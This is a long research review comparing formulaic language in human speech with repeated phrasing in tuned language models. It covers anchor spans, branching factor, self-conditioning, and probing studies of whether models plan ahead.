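Bozzone cites a 1988 study by Wanta and Meggett in which sports announcers used more clichés when a game departed from its expected outcome. Because the job stays constant, this is a better test of load, but announcers also have more occasions to use clichés about surprises when a game is surprising. They also used more clichés in games between highly ranked teams, which could reflect the pressure of a big occasion or the language people expect at one.

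When fog hides the far side of the course, a race caller has no formula for the situation and has to make up a sentence. This is something like a test of how callers speak when their formulas are taken away. Kuiper does not compare the fluency of these sentences with the rest of the call, but the comparison would show whether callers falter without formulas.

### How much ordinary language is ready-made

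In 2000 Britt Erman and Beatrice Warren measured how much of ordinary English is ready-made. They counted "prefabs", combinations of at least two words that native speakers prefer to an equally possible alternative. Repetition alone did not make a combination a prefab. "Black cat" may occur many times, but a speaker can change it freely, whereas adding "very" to "black box" changes what it means.

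Bozzone reports that they found prefabs filling 58.6% of 5,000 word positions in speech and 52.3% of 5,246 in writing. Writers can take their time but use ready-made wording almost as much as speakers do, so time pressure explains little of the total. It may explain more about which kinds of prefab people use. Phrases that manage the conversation, such as "I mean" and "as I said", made up 16.7% of the prefabs in speech and only 2.4% in writing. Phrases that refer to things and events, such as "a waste of time", made up 38.8% in speech and 71.5% in writing.

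Other methods give different totals. Among the studies that Conklin and Schmitt list, Rayson put the formulaic share of text at 15%, Foster found 32%, and Biber and colleagues found that recurrent word sequences covered around 30% of the words in conversation and 21% in academic prose. So a claim that model text is "highly formulaic" means little without a human figure obtained in the same way. Base models learn from human writing, so we should expect them to produce a lot of ready-made wording even before preference tuning.

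Oppenheim (2000) comes close to measuring anchor spans in people. The study compared practice and final versions of a short speech and counted the word strings that were identical in both. These made up 66% of the speech on average, with a range of 48% to 80%. The two cases are not equivalent, because the speakers could remember their practice runs, while a model samples each answer without access to the others. But people who speak twice on one topic evidently repeat themselves word for word, and a model's repetition would have to be compared with theirs.

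### Whether formulas are easier to process

Reading experiments support the idea that familiar phrases take less effort. In 2008 Conklin and Schmitt had people read short stories one line at a time, pressing a button for the next line. Some lines contained a formula such as "everything but the kitchen sink", and others contained a matched string that wasn't one. Both native speakers and proficient learners moved on faster after the formulas.

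Underwood, Schmitt and Galpin (2004) tracked eye movements instead, which avoids the delay of pressing a button. They compared the last word of an idiom, such as "teeth" in "by the skin of his teeth", with the same word in an ordinary sentence about a dentist. Native speakers looked at the word less often and for less time when it ended the idiom, presumably because they already expected it.

Familiarity can also make the parts of a phrase harder to notice. Sosa and MacFarlane (2002) asked native speakers to listen for the word "of" in pairs such as "kind of". The listeners responded correctly to 37% of the very common pairs and 60% of the rarer ones, and were slower on the common pairs. Sosa and MacFarlane concluded that people store the very common pairs as single units.

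Evidence from speaking is thinner. Bannard and Matthews (2008) found that two- and three-year-olds repeated frequent phrases such as "a drink of milk" faster and more accurately than rarer ones such as "a drink of tea". Dechert (1983) studied a German learner of English whose speech became smoother when she used formulas. He called them "islands of reliability" and suggested that they anchor the planning of what comes next. Li and colleagues propose a similar role for anchor spans, but Dechert's evidence comes from a single speaker.

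The linguist Alison Wray (2012), in *What Do We (Think We) Know About Formulaic Language*, questions the usual interpretation of the speed results. People might respond quickly because they retrieve the phrase whole, or only because practice has made them faster at putting it together. Similarly, a high probability for every token in a phrase shows that the phrase is predictable, but not whether the model handles it as a unit.

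### Wray's account: effort, order and belonging

If writers with plenty of time use nearly as many prefabs as speakers, formulas must do more than relieve time pressure. In *The Function of Formulaic Sequences* (2002), Wray uses scripted weather forecasts to show that formulas can help the hearer even when they save the speaker no effort. The presenter doesn't have to improvise, but the listener has to pick out the relevant details as they go by.

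Formulas also help people organise what they say. "On the other hand" signals a coming contrast, and Conklin and Schmitt include such signalling among the main uses of formulaic language.

Wray's central claim is that people depend on others to meet many of their needs, and that one way they win cooperation is by using wording current in their community. This wording marks the speaker as a member of the group and lowers the risk of misunderstanding, because familiar phrases need less decoding. Wray and Grace argue that formulaic language can also mark insiders and keep outsiders at a distance. In *Formulaic Sequences as a Regulatory Mechanism for Cognitive Perturbations* (2017), Wray combines the social and mental functions, arguing that formulas help speakers stay fluent and still achieve their social goals when something disturbs their control of language.

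Listeners enforce these conventions. Kuiper retells an experiment by the linguist Charles Ferguson, who stopped answering his secretary's "good morning" and just gave her a friendly smile. By the second day he was getting strange looks from several staff, and on the third he gave up, afraid of lasting damage. The greeting carried almost no information, but people reacted badly when it was missing. Such reactions keep a phrase in use, which makes them the nearest human parallel to the reward explanation.

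But approval depends on the setting. Wray cites a study by Gruber (2009) in which stock expressions of regret could make defendants in court seem insincere. She also reports that people learning a second language tend to overuse a small set of formulas, often with little sense of which situations suit them. A model's use of stock phrases resembles this habit more than it resembles a race call, because race callers have hundreds of phrases and use each in its place.

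### What takes the place of time pressure in a model

Kuiper argues that speakers rely on formulas because their working memory is small, but a model has different limits. His example "The boy the man the people loved saw died" is grammatical, but listeners cannot follow it. They can work it out with pencil and paper because they no longer have to hold the first half in mind while they process the second. A model can likewise always reread its own output, so it doesn't need stock phrases to keep track of an earlier subject or tense.

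A speaker can pause to find the right word, but in ordinary decoding a model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each new token, however hard the choice, and then has to output one. This limit is the closest thing a model has to time pressure. It can get more computation before a difficult choice only by writing more tokens first, as models do when they reason at length before answering.

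A stock lead-in could in principle work like "And going up with them is", by giving the model several more steps of computation before the token that matters. The research on speakers can't show whether models use phrases this way. An experimenter could test this by replacing the lead-in with neutral filler of the same length. If the extra computation were the only benefit, a model trained with the filler should do just as well.

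Kuiper's point about limiting choices applies more directly to language models, because it fits Li and colleagues' argument about the risk of sampling a bad token. But the phrase has to lead to a useful continuation, or the risk returns when the phrase ends.

His finding that each formula belongs to one place in the plan may be the one that applies best to language models. A caller has to remember how far the call has got, but a model can get this information from its own output if the phrases there mark each stage. A phrase that always introduces the third step of an explanation, for example, also shows that two steps are complete, whereas a stock phrase that turns up anywhere doesn't show how much is done. Phrases that help a model keep its place in a long answer should therefore be closely linked to particular positions, and blocking them should make the model skip or repeat parts of the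 answer.

Even then, a paraphrase would usually guide the reader just as well. Race callers need ready-made phrases because of the load they work under, but it is tradition that leads them all to say "round the Showgrounds bend they come" rather than "round the Showgrounds bend they trot". Likewise, the difficulty of writing a long answer could explain why a model uses a transition at a certain point. To explain why it keeps using the same words, researchers have to look at the text it learned from and the answers its training rewarded.

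## Repeated spans in Llama 2 chat models

The main evidence from models for the coherence explanation dates from 2024, when Li and colleagues compared base models with the chat models built from them. They mostly used Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and ran some tests on OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Both are now old, and later work has tested parts of the argument on newer models. Some of those results count against it.

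### How the study finds anchor spans

Li and colleagues took 80 short prompts from the Vicuna dataset, an early test set for chatbots, and sampled 100 answers to each from base and chat models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. At the same sampling settings, the chat models' answers were so much less varied that a comparison would have shown little else. The researchers therefore set top-p to 0.9 for the chat models and 0.7 for the base models, which roughly equalised the variety of short sequences. The table gives the share of 4-grams (sequences of four tokens) that were unique.

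| Model and threshold | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 0.9 | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| Base, 0.7 | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Chat, 0.9 | 45.1% | 44.2% |

The match is only approximate. By this measure, the 70B base model was still slightly more varied than its chat version, while the 7B chat model was more varied than its base model.

Two sets of answers can have the same overall variety and still differ in where it lies. One may vary a little everywhere, the other a lot in some places and hardly at all in others. To find the fixed places, Li and colleagues lined up the 100 answers to each prompt with MAFFT, a program that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. If one answer has an extra clause near the top, everything after it sits further along than in the other answers, and MAFFT inserts gaps until the matching passages line up again. The researchers then picked out anchor spans in three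 steps:

1. They listed every string that met the thresholds of 30 characters and a fifth of the answers at the same aligned position. A string that occurred at two positions counted as two spans.
2. They ranked the strings by how many answers contained them, then by length.
3. They took the top string, recounted the others so that overlapping strings did not count twice, and repeated this until they had at most six.

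Six was a limit for the diagrams, so the number of spans in a diagram doesn't measure how formulaic the answers are.

One of the prompts was "What are the main differences between Python and JavaScript programming languages?" The diagram for it shows each span as a block and the answers as lines connecting the blocks. Nearly all of the chat model's answers contained several of the same long spans, word for word and in the same order, with different text in between. Li and colleagues drew similar diagrams for questions about gene editing, stress, working from home and quantum computing, most of which they had chosen at random. The base model's answers to the prompts in these diagrams shared no such sequence of spans.

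Thirty characters is short enough that an answer can supply an anchor span just by restating the question in words copied from the prompt. For example, "The main differences between Python" has 35 characters.

### How much the answers share

On average, the most common 10-gram for a prompt appeared in about 60% of the chat model's answers, nearly twice the rate for the base model. A quarter of the chat model's answers shared a 25-gram, about the length of a sentence. Repeated passages appeared in the middle of answers as well as in openings and closings.

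The overlap was highest near the beginning and end of the answers. If anchor spans exist to stop a long answer from drifting, one might expect more of them in the middle, after errors have built up. But the averaging makes overlap in the middle harder to detect. Li and colleagues rescaled the aligned answers for each prompt to 100 points, then averaged over all 80 prompts. This lines up the openings and the endings, but a shared passage may come a third of the way through the answers to one prompt and halfway through the answers to another, so averaging blurs it.

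The peak at the end is more interesting because the answers converge again after diverging. A plan could cause this, but so could a tendency to close with the same kind of summary.

### Confident on its own text, worse on everyone else's

When the chat model was continuing its own text, its most probable next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For the base model the figure was well below 0.7, on its own text and on human writing alike. On human writing the chat model lost its confidence, and it spread its probability over slightly more tokens than the base model did. Li and colleagues conclude that chat models depend heavily on self-conditioning: once they have started an answer, they stay in a region where they are sure what comes next. (The branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, measures the same narrowing more finely.)

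The sampler adds to the effect, because any token whose probability reaches the 0.9 threshold becomes the only candidate. But the sampler alone can't explain the contrast with the base model, since Li and colleagues used the same threshold for both models in this test.

The chat models also became worse at predicting other people's text. The usual measure is perplexity, a model's average uncertainty expressed as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. Li and colleagues tested nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, news stories published after the models' development and conversations with assistants. The chat models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine, even the assistant conversations, which most resemble their intended use. Further training on each collection did not close the gap.

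High perplexity could just mean that a model ranks possible next words correctly but assigns too much probability to the top one. To check this, the researchers counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one on LAMBADA, a set of story passages in which the model has to supply the last word.

| Model | Correct on first guess | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
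| 7B chat | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B chat | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The ranking got worse too, although the larger model lost only about one percentage point on its first guess.

Li and colleagues see a trade-off here that may be fundamental. A model that predicts text well has to keep track of everything that might plausibly follow, while one that acts towards a goal does better if it limits what can follow. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) suggests that the trade-off is narrower. Reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's accuracy in predicting how a computer terminal would respond to commands from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the model also became better at carrying out tasks. The reward was for prediction, however, and the model was predicting an environment rather than arbitrary documents. So learning to act need not make a model worse at predicting the results of its actions, though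 it may still make the model worse at predicting what other people write.

### Errors in a long answer

Li and colleagues argue that a goal-directed model needs to limit its own options because it cannot plan well when its own future tokens are sampled at random. A prompt leaves most choices open, and a base model settles them by sampling from all the documents that might follow. It also weights the most recent text heavily, because in human writing recent text usually predicts the next words better than earlier text. One incoherent token can therefore pull the rest of the answer off course.

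Let ε be the chance that any one token is a bad choice, so that the chance of a good one is 1 − ε. If the choices are independent, the chance of ℓ good tokens in a row is (1 − ε)^ℓ, and

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − ε)^ℓ

With ε = 0.001 and ℓ = 1,000, this comes to about 63%. The formula printed in the paper, 1 − P(error)^ℓ, is evidently a mistake, because it would make failure almost certain even for a single token.

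The argument goes back to *Faith and Fate* (2023), which derived how errors build up when a model repeats an imperfect step, and tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. Errors do less damage in prose than in multiplication, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, because a clumsy sentence about Python does not make the next paragraph incorrect.

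The formula also assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Li and colleagues expect self-conditioning to raise the real risk, while *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the risk is lower, since models routinely correct themselves partway through and most tokens carry very little risk. It divides an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, which hold the text together over long distances, and the rest:

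P(no error) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non the much lower rate for the others. Suppose, for illustration, that only 50 key tokens carry any risk, each with a 2% error rate. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 tokens is then 64%, almost the same as before. For a 3,000-token answer, the uniform formula gives 95%, but the chance is 80% if the answer has only 80 key tokens. If errors cluster this way, a stock sentence lowers the risk only if it determines one of the key tokens.

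Even under the uniform formula, fixed passages reduce the chance of an error less than one might expect. If they make up 400 of the 1,000 tokens and never contain an error, there is still a 45% chance of at least one error in the other 600. Anchor spans would be much more valuable if they let a model recover, so that a mistake in one paragraph did not affect the text after the next span. Researchers could test this by planting an error in a half-finished answer and checking whether the model still reaches the next span and whether the text after it is sound.

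Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, agree that errors accumulate, but attribute this to the rule that a sampled token is final. Their sampler revisits a window of recent tokens and can replace some of them. This suggests another way to test whether anchor spans are a defence against mistakes that a model cannot undo. If they are, a model trained from the start with a sampler like this should rely on them less.

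### The Bellman equation

Li and colleagues restate their argument in the language of reinforcement learning. The Bellman equation gives the value V of a state s, meaning the most reward an agent can expect to collect from there on:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) }

The agent chooses an action a and receives an immediate reward R(s, a). P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to the state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the agent is writing, the state is the text so far.

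If the agent's action has no effect on what happens next, P is the same for every action and planning is pointless. At the other extreme, an agent that can choose its next state does at least as well as one that has to accept an average. For example, if one continuation is worth 10 and another is worth 2, an agent that can choose gets 10, while one that lands on either with equal chance gets 6 on average.

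According to Li and colleagues, training leads the model back to passages that previously scored well because RLHF begins near the random end of the spectrum.

This argument has a gap. In text generation, the environment adds no randomness because it only appends the token the model sampled. All the randomness is in the model's choices, and training can reduce it without favouring any particular wording. A model could pick one of fifty outlines in its first sentence and then follow it closely. It would have as much control over the rest of its answer as a model with only one outline, but a hundred of its samples would share few spans.

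The equation gives a reason for a model to be predictable within an answer, but not for its answers to resemble each other. To explain why a model would settle on one outline instead of using fifty, Li and colleagues have to add that it favours passages that have already earned a high score, which is the reward explanation. Maximising a reward concentrates probability even when there is nothing to plan. For example, if the only aim were the highest expected score, a model asked for a single word would give the top-scoring one every time.

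### What a reward for one standard answer would produce

The study's measurements cannot establish whether the repeated spans help coherence or only reflect what raters liked. If raters preferred comparisons of two programming languages that restate the question, cover the same points in the same order and close with a summary, training on their judgements would make that answer more likely. A hundred samples would then share long spans in a fixed order, and the model would be very confident on its own text and less accurate on other people's, even if the spans did not help coherence.

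Li and colleagues did not remove the spans to test whether the answers would stay coherent. Later suppression experiments attempt this kind of test for stock phrases. Li and colleagues also compared base models only with finished chat models, so their results don't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT.

The base models may also differ less from the chat models than they appear to. A base model given a bare question might continue with a forum thread, an exam paper or more questions, whereas a chat model would answer it. Part of the base model's variety then comes from producing different kinds of document.

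### Newer models

Peter West, one of Li's co-authors, returned to this problem two years later. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked three newer base models to complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama 3.1 8B's completions varied widely and included a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then added "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence. With this prefix, 87% of Llama 3.1's metaphors compared time to a river, and 85% of Olmo 3 7B's compared it to a thief.

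These models had not been preference-tuned, and their completions were at most 30 tokens long, so neither a reward nor the length of the output can have caused the convergence. Some of it may come from chatbot text in the training data, which Fortier and colleagues suggest may be why the third model, Qwen3 8B, converged with less prompting. Their experiment concerns the idea behind a metaphor rather than a verbatim span, so it doesn't show that base models have anchor spans. It does show that a base model's output can look much more varied than the model's preferences would suggest if nobody prompts it to write like an assistant.

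*Artificial Hivemind* sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from a much wider range of models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. This shows that newer models also give similar answers when sampled repeatedly, but it does not replicate the anchor-span result, because the score compares meaning as well as wording and ignores order.

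The study's examples of overlap between models are harder to explain by a need for coherence. Two Qwen models gave the identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", and models from different companies also shared phrases. A need for coherence could explain why each model settles on some fixed wording, but not why separate models settle on the same wording. Shared training data or learning from one another's output are better candidates for explaining that overlap.

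Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting alone reliably made answers more varied by the same kind of measure, so the sameness is easier to change than we would expect if long answers needed it for structure. It would be worth measuring whether prompting for variety makes long answers less coherent, as it should if they depend on a few familiar passages.

### Whether models plan ahead in text

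Li and colleagues describe chat models as thinking ahead, and they tested this with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally at each token, to find out what information they contain. For the 7B models, the probes used the hidden states at layer 28 of 32 to predict the tokens one, two and three steps beyond the next one. They predicted these tokens better for the chat model than for the base model when each was writing its own text.

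That isn't evidence of more planning, because the chat model's text is itself easier to predict, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In their cross-check, the base model's hidden states predicted the chat model's text better than the chat model's hidden states predicted the base model's text.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe can recover many future tokens from a model that isn't planning, such as one that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose the words in between so that the later word fits.

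Their clearest case is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" only if "accountant" is coming. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, features representing "accountant" were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. The smallest models always wrote "a". This counts as planning, but only one word past the article.

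Rhyme requires more foresight. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier finding about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it represented both "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line. It normally ended that line with "a starving rabbit", but when researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote "a powerful habit".

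Other models mostly don't work this way. Nainani and colleagues gave the same couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and chose the rhyme only at the last word. The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied often identified the rhyming sound early but rarely built the line towards a particular word.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models with up to 70 billion parameters by replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in every other model, even where a probe could predict the coming rhyme from that position. Those models instead used the rhyming word in the first line when generating the rhyme.

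Nainani and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on programming problems. Both versions planned on some problems, for example by preparing for the "1" that would make a sorting function use the second item in each pair, but the base version did so less successfully. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have refined an existing ability, which weakens the idea that models learn to plan when they are trained as assistants.

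Ma and Rui found that in ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *ParaScopes* (2025) examined Llama 3.2 3B at paragraph breaks and found information about the coming paragraph roughly equivalent to seeing five to ten tokens ahead, with only weak signs of a longer outline. How far ahead models plan also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models planned only a few tokens ahead in text generated from a formal grammar but much further when they had to find a path through a network.

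An outline of anchor spans can extend over hundreds of tokens, much further than these measurements of prose reach, but the model may not need to plan all of it in advance. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), Llama and Qwen models generated random samples one after another. The signal for future tokens fell steeply with distance but grew stronger as the model's own output accumulated. By the end, it accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in future tokens for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. The models became consistent by conditioning on what they had already written.

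Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the longest texts in this line of research. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, they had four recent chat models write 500 stories each, divided the stories into events, and labelled each event by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the world around them. At the end of each event, probes could predict the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how often each type occurred overall.

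Jung and colleagues then trained other predictors on only the text up to the same point. Predictors using the hidden states did better than both of the main text-based predictors only for the next event. For later events, the text alone might have allowed equally good predictions.

This doesn't rule out a weaker version of the coherence explanation, in which anchor spans mark how far the answer has got, like a race caller's formulas. The model would need little foresight for this, because it can get the order from the text already written and from what it has learned about such answers. But as in race calls, the need for a marker doesn't explain why the wording stays the same.

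## How the choice of next words narrows as an output grows

Li and colleagues found that when a chat model continues its own text, its most probable next token has an average probability of nearly 0.9. That average doesn't show whether the choice of next token narrows as the text grows. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this position by position in Llama 2 and newer models, and tried to separate the effect of tuning from that of the growing text.

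### Branching factor

Their measure is the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. At each step the model has a probability p for every candidate token, and the entropy of the choice is

H = −Σ p × ln p

The exponential of H is the effective number of options, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors about time. For two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, it is about 1.4. For an answer of N tokens, the branching factor B uses the average entropy per token:

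B = exp((H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N)

Here each H is itself an average over the texts that the model might have written up to that point.

Differences in branching factor compound with each token. Over ten tokens, a constant branching factor of 12 allows 12¹⁰ continuations, or about 62 billion, while a factor of 1.2 allows 1.2¹⁰, or about six.

Averaging over every possible text is infeasible, so Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each prompt, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For short answers, they calculated the exact entropy at every step. For long ones, they used the average −ln p of the sampled tokens, which took less computation. A single token's −ln p is a noisy estimate of the entropy at its step, but the errors average out over a long answer. They then took the exponential of the result and averaged over the prompts in each task.

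Fifty samples will miss some of the rare answers that diverge from the rest, so the true values are somewhat higher than the estimates. The entropy also covers only the tokens that top-p sampling keeps. A token with a 90% probability therefore counts as one option rather than 1.4, and the branching factor depends on both the model and the sampler.

### What tuning does and what length does

Yang and colleagues gave base and tuned Llama models exam questions, news headlines, story plots and a task that bans certain words. Tuning typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, and at the start of some outputs it fell from about 12 to 1.2. They later checked this pattern on Qwen and OLMo 2 models. Among the Llama models, tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

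The branching factor also usually fell as the output grew, in both base and tuned models, though it rose in places. This trend appeared even when the prompt was a string of random tokens, which gives the model no topic to plan for.

Only the lower starting level helps explain why a model's answers to one prompt resemble each other. If the branching factor were 12 for the first ten tokens and 1 from then on, every answer would be predictable after its tenth token, but there would still be about 62 billion different answers. The branching factor doesn't measure whether answers share phrases, because it counts the options that follow from one text at a time. Yang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the branching factor and the variety of word sequences in their samples.

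Some of the drop in the starting level may be harmless. Lake, Choi and Durrett concluded in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that variety appears to fall after tuning largely because tuned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful content and write longer answers that combine what several base-model answers would have covered.

### Replacing the text a model has written

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment on three pairs of base and tuned models to answer a question from peer review about why the branching factor falls even after random strings. In the ordinary condition, the model continued its own text. In the other, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of that text with random tokens and let the model continue from there.

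The branching factor jumped at the point of substitution, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both base and tuned models, but the tuned models' branching factor stayed lower throughout and fell again faster. One tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had so few options to begin with that noise may have distorted its curve. Yang and colleagues conclude that the fall with length comes from self-conditioning, and that tuning sets the level of the branching factor and the speed of its early fall.

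The second half of the result is stronger than the first. Narrowing resumed after meaningless text, so it doesn't require a sensible task or a plan. But the random tokens were nonsense as well as not being the model's own writing, so the nonsense alone may explain the jump. Replacing the opening with fluent human prose of the same length would show whether it matters who wrote the text. Li and colleagues' results on human writing suggest that authorship matters more for tuned models than for base models.

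### Base models without a filter

Other research found the opposite trend in base models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models from four families continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy per token rose as the output grew. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) plots entropy by position and shows the same rise in GPT-2 and an older type of network.

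Llama 2 and Llama 3 appear in both sets of experiments, so the choice of models can't explain the contrast. The most likely cause is the sampler. Cao and colleagues did not filter out unlikely tokens, whereas top-p sampling at 0.9 removes most of them. They suggest that a rare token makes the text unfamiliar to the model, which leaves it less sure what comes next and more likely to pick another odd token. That fits the substitution experiment, in which a block of strange tokens had the same effect immediately. Self-conditioning therefore seems to narrow the choice of next words while the text is ordinary and widen it once the text becomes unusual.

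This supports the coherence explanation's premise that long outputs need something to limit the choice of tokens. Making models larger barely reduces the error. For the two kinds of prose, it shrank so slowly with scale that cutting it tenfold could take ten billion times as much data. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both reduced entropy but made the model worse at predicting human text. In the largest models, tuning reduced entropy too far.

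But a limit on choice need not favour any particular phrase. A top-p filter, for example, keeps base models from drifting without favouring any wording. Cao and colleagues also prove that, in theory, a model could keep its entropy stable without getting worse at predicting human text. Their procedure lowers the probability of tokens that would make the rest of the text hard to predict. This is close to what Li and colleagues think chat models have learned to do, except that the procedure preserves the range of things the model can write. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and candidate token, but it means that models can, in principle, stay coherent without their outputs becoming alike.

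### Nudging a base model with an assistant's words

Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already produce. They tested this with nudging. The base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of each answer. Whenever its most probable token had a low probability, the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of these interventions came early. The base model's branching factor then fell quickly on a set of general requests and more slowly on exam questions.

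The helper was the weaker model, so its ability is unlikely to explain the effect. However, it supplied words exactly where the base model was unsure, so the method directly removed some of the uncertain choices. A fair control would take the same number of words from a model with a different style, such as one trained on encyclopaedia articles. Fortier and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with metaphors by giving the base models one fixed opening.

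A few tokens can also settle the form of an answer in models that are already tuned. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) compared three tuned models' token probabilities with and without an extra constraint in the prompt. The gap between the two sets of probabilities grew within the first three to five tokens and then levelled off. In one example, Llama began its unconstrained explanation of gradient descent with a bold title and the constrained one with "Gradient descent is a way to find". The comparison used only five prompts, and two texts that begin differently will also differ in their next words.

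If nudging works as Yang and colleagues believe, it makes the origin of a phrase harder to trace. When raters like answers that open with "Sure", for example, training would make that opening more common, along with the phrases that usually follow it in the base model, even if no rater cared about those phrases and they add nothing to the text. Researchers who trace a phrase to preference tuning should therefore check whether it still becomes more frequent when the opening is held fixed.

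### Steadier answers after long reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering tend to give the same answer each time. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the long chain of reasoning, which moves the final answer to a later point, where few options remain. They compared ordinary Llama models with versions trained on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models had a lower branching factor at the same positions, starting from the earliest tokens measured, so length is only part of the cause.

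The table shows their results on science and mathematics exam questions. The usual settings are temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, and the open settings are temperature 1 with no top-p filter. The last two columns use the usual settings. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy when the model answers each question once.

| Model | Accuracy, usual settings | Accuracy, open settings | Branching factor | Spread |
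|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 1.28 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 1.31 | 27.8 |
| Llama 8B, long reasoning | 66.3% | 59.7% | 1.23 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 1.31 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 1.35 | 36.4 |

Among models of the same size, those with a lower branching factor have steadier results. This pattern doesn't hold across sizes, since the 8B reasoning model has the lowest branching factor in the table but a spread close to that of the 70B base model. The gap between base and tuned models is also tiny at these settings, compared with the factor of 2 to 5 at temperature 1.

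The accuracy columns are more informative about coherence. The base and tuned 70B models did equally well under the usual sampling settings. When the sampler let unlikely tokens through, the base model's accuracy fell by 14.5 percentage points and the tuned model's by 2.6. A concentrated distribution evidently protects a chain of reasoning from bad tokens, but this doesn't show that stock phrases provide the protection.

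Yang and colleagues also cut the 8B reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token and had it write new continuations. Accuracy dropped, which they took as a sign that the model was already committed to a path and could not change it without losing accuracy. That conclusion is doubtful, because a new continuation sampled from the same model at the same settings is as likely to be correct as the original, so average accuracy should not change. The drop must have another source, such as how they selected the answers or a change in settings.

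### Whether the narrowing is a response to load

The fall in branching factor somewhat resembles how race callers turn to a limited stock of formulas as the pressure on them rises. But a longer output isn't necessarily harder to write, because each new sentence gives the model more to predict from as well as more to stay consistent with.

Human writing shows little of this narrowing. When Cao and colleagues had models predict human texts token by token, the average error stayed mostly constant or fell slightly from beginning to end. A long text can therefore remain coherent without becoming much more predictable, at least when its author can revise it.

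Yang and colleagues found that the model had a wider choice of tokens in two cases where they made the task harder. In one, the prompt described a robot carrying a fragile package through a warehouse. The model had more options when the next message reported that a cart blocked the corridor and the robot's grip was failing than when it reported that all was going to plan. Replacing the message with random characters also widened the choice. In the task with banned words, a longer list of bans could widen it too.

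These results count against the idea that models narrow their choices in response to difficulty. They are not decisive, because even a race caller who relies on stock phrases has to improvise when none fits, as in fog. The branching factor also doesn't measure how many of the remaining options are stock phrases.

Self-conditioning can also cause repetition that has no apparent use. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested models that listen and speak at the same time. The experimenters inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. The model said it more often when they had inserted it more times. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) found that two text models in conversation can get stuck in similar repetition, although a limit of 50 tokens per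 turn kept cutting their sentences short.

This sensitivity to recent text doesn't depend on preference tuning. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2026) had sixteen models continue existing dialogues and found that they often matched the style of the conversation more closely than the original human speakers had. The tuned models matched it less closely than their base versions did. Tuning may therefore introduce a phrase more often than it strengthens the tendency to repeat it.

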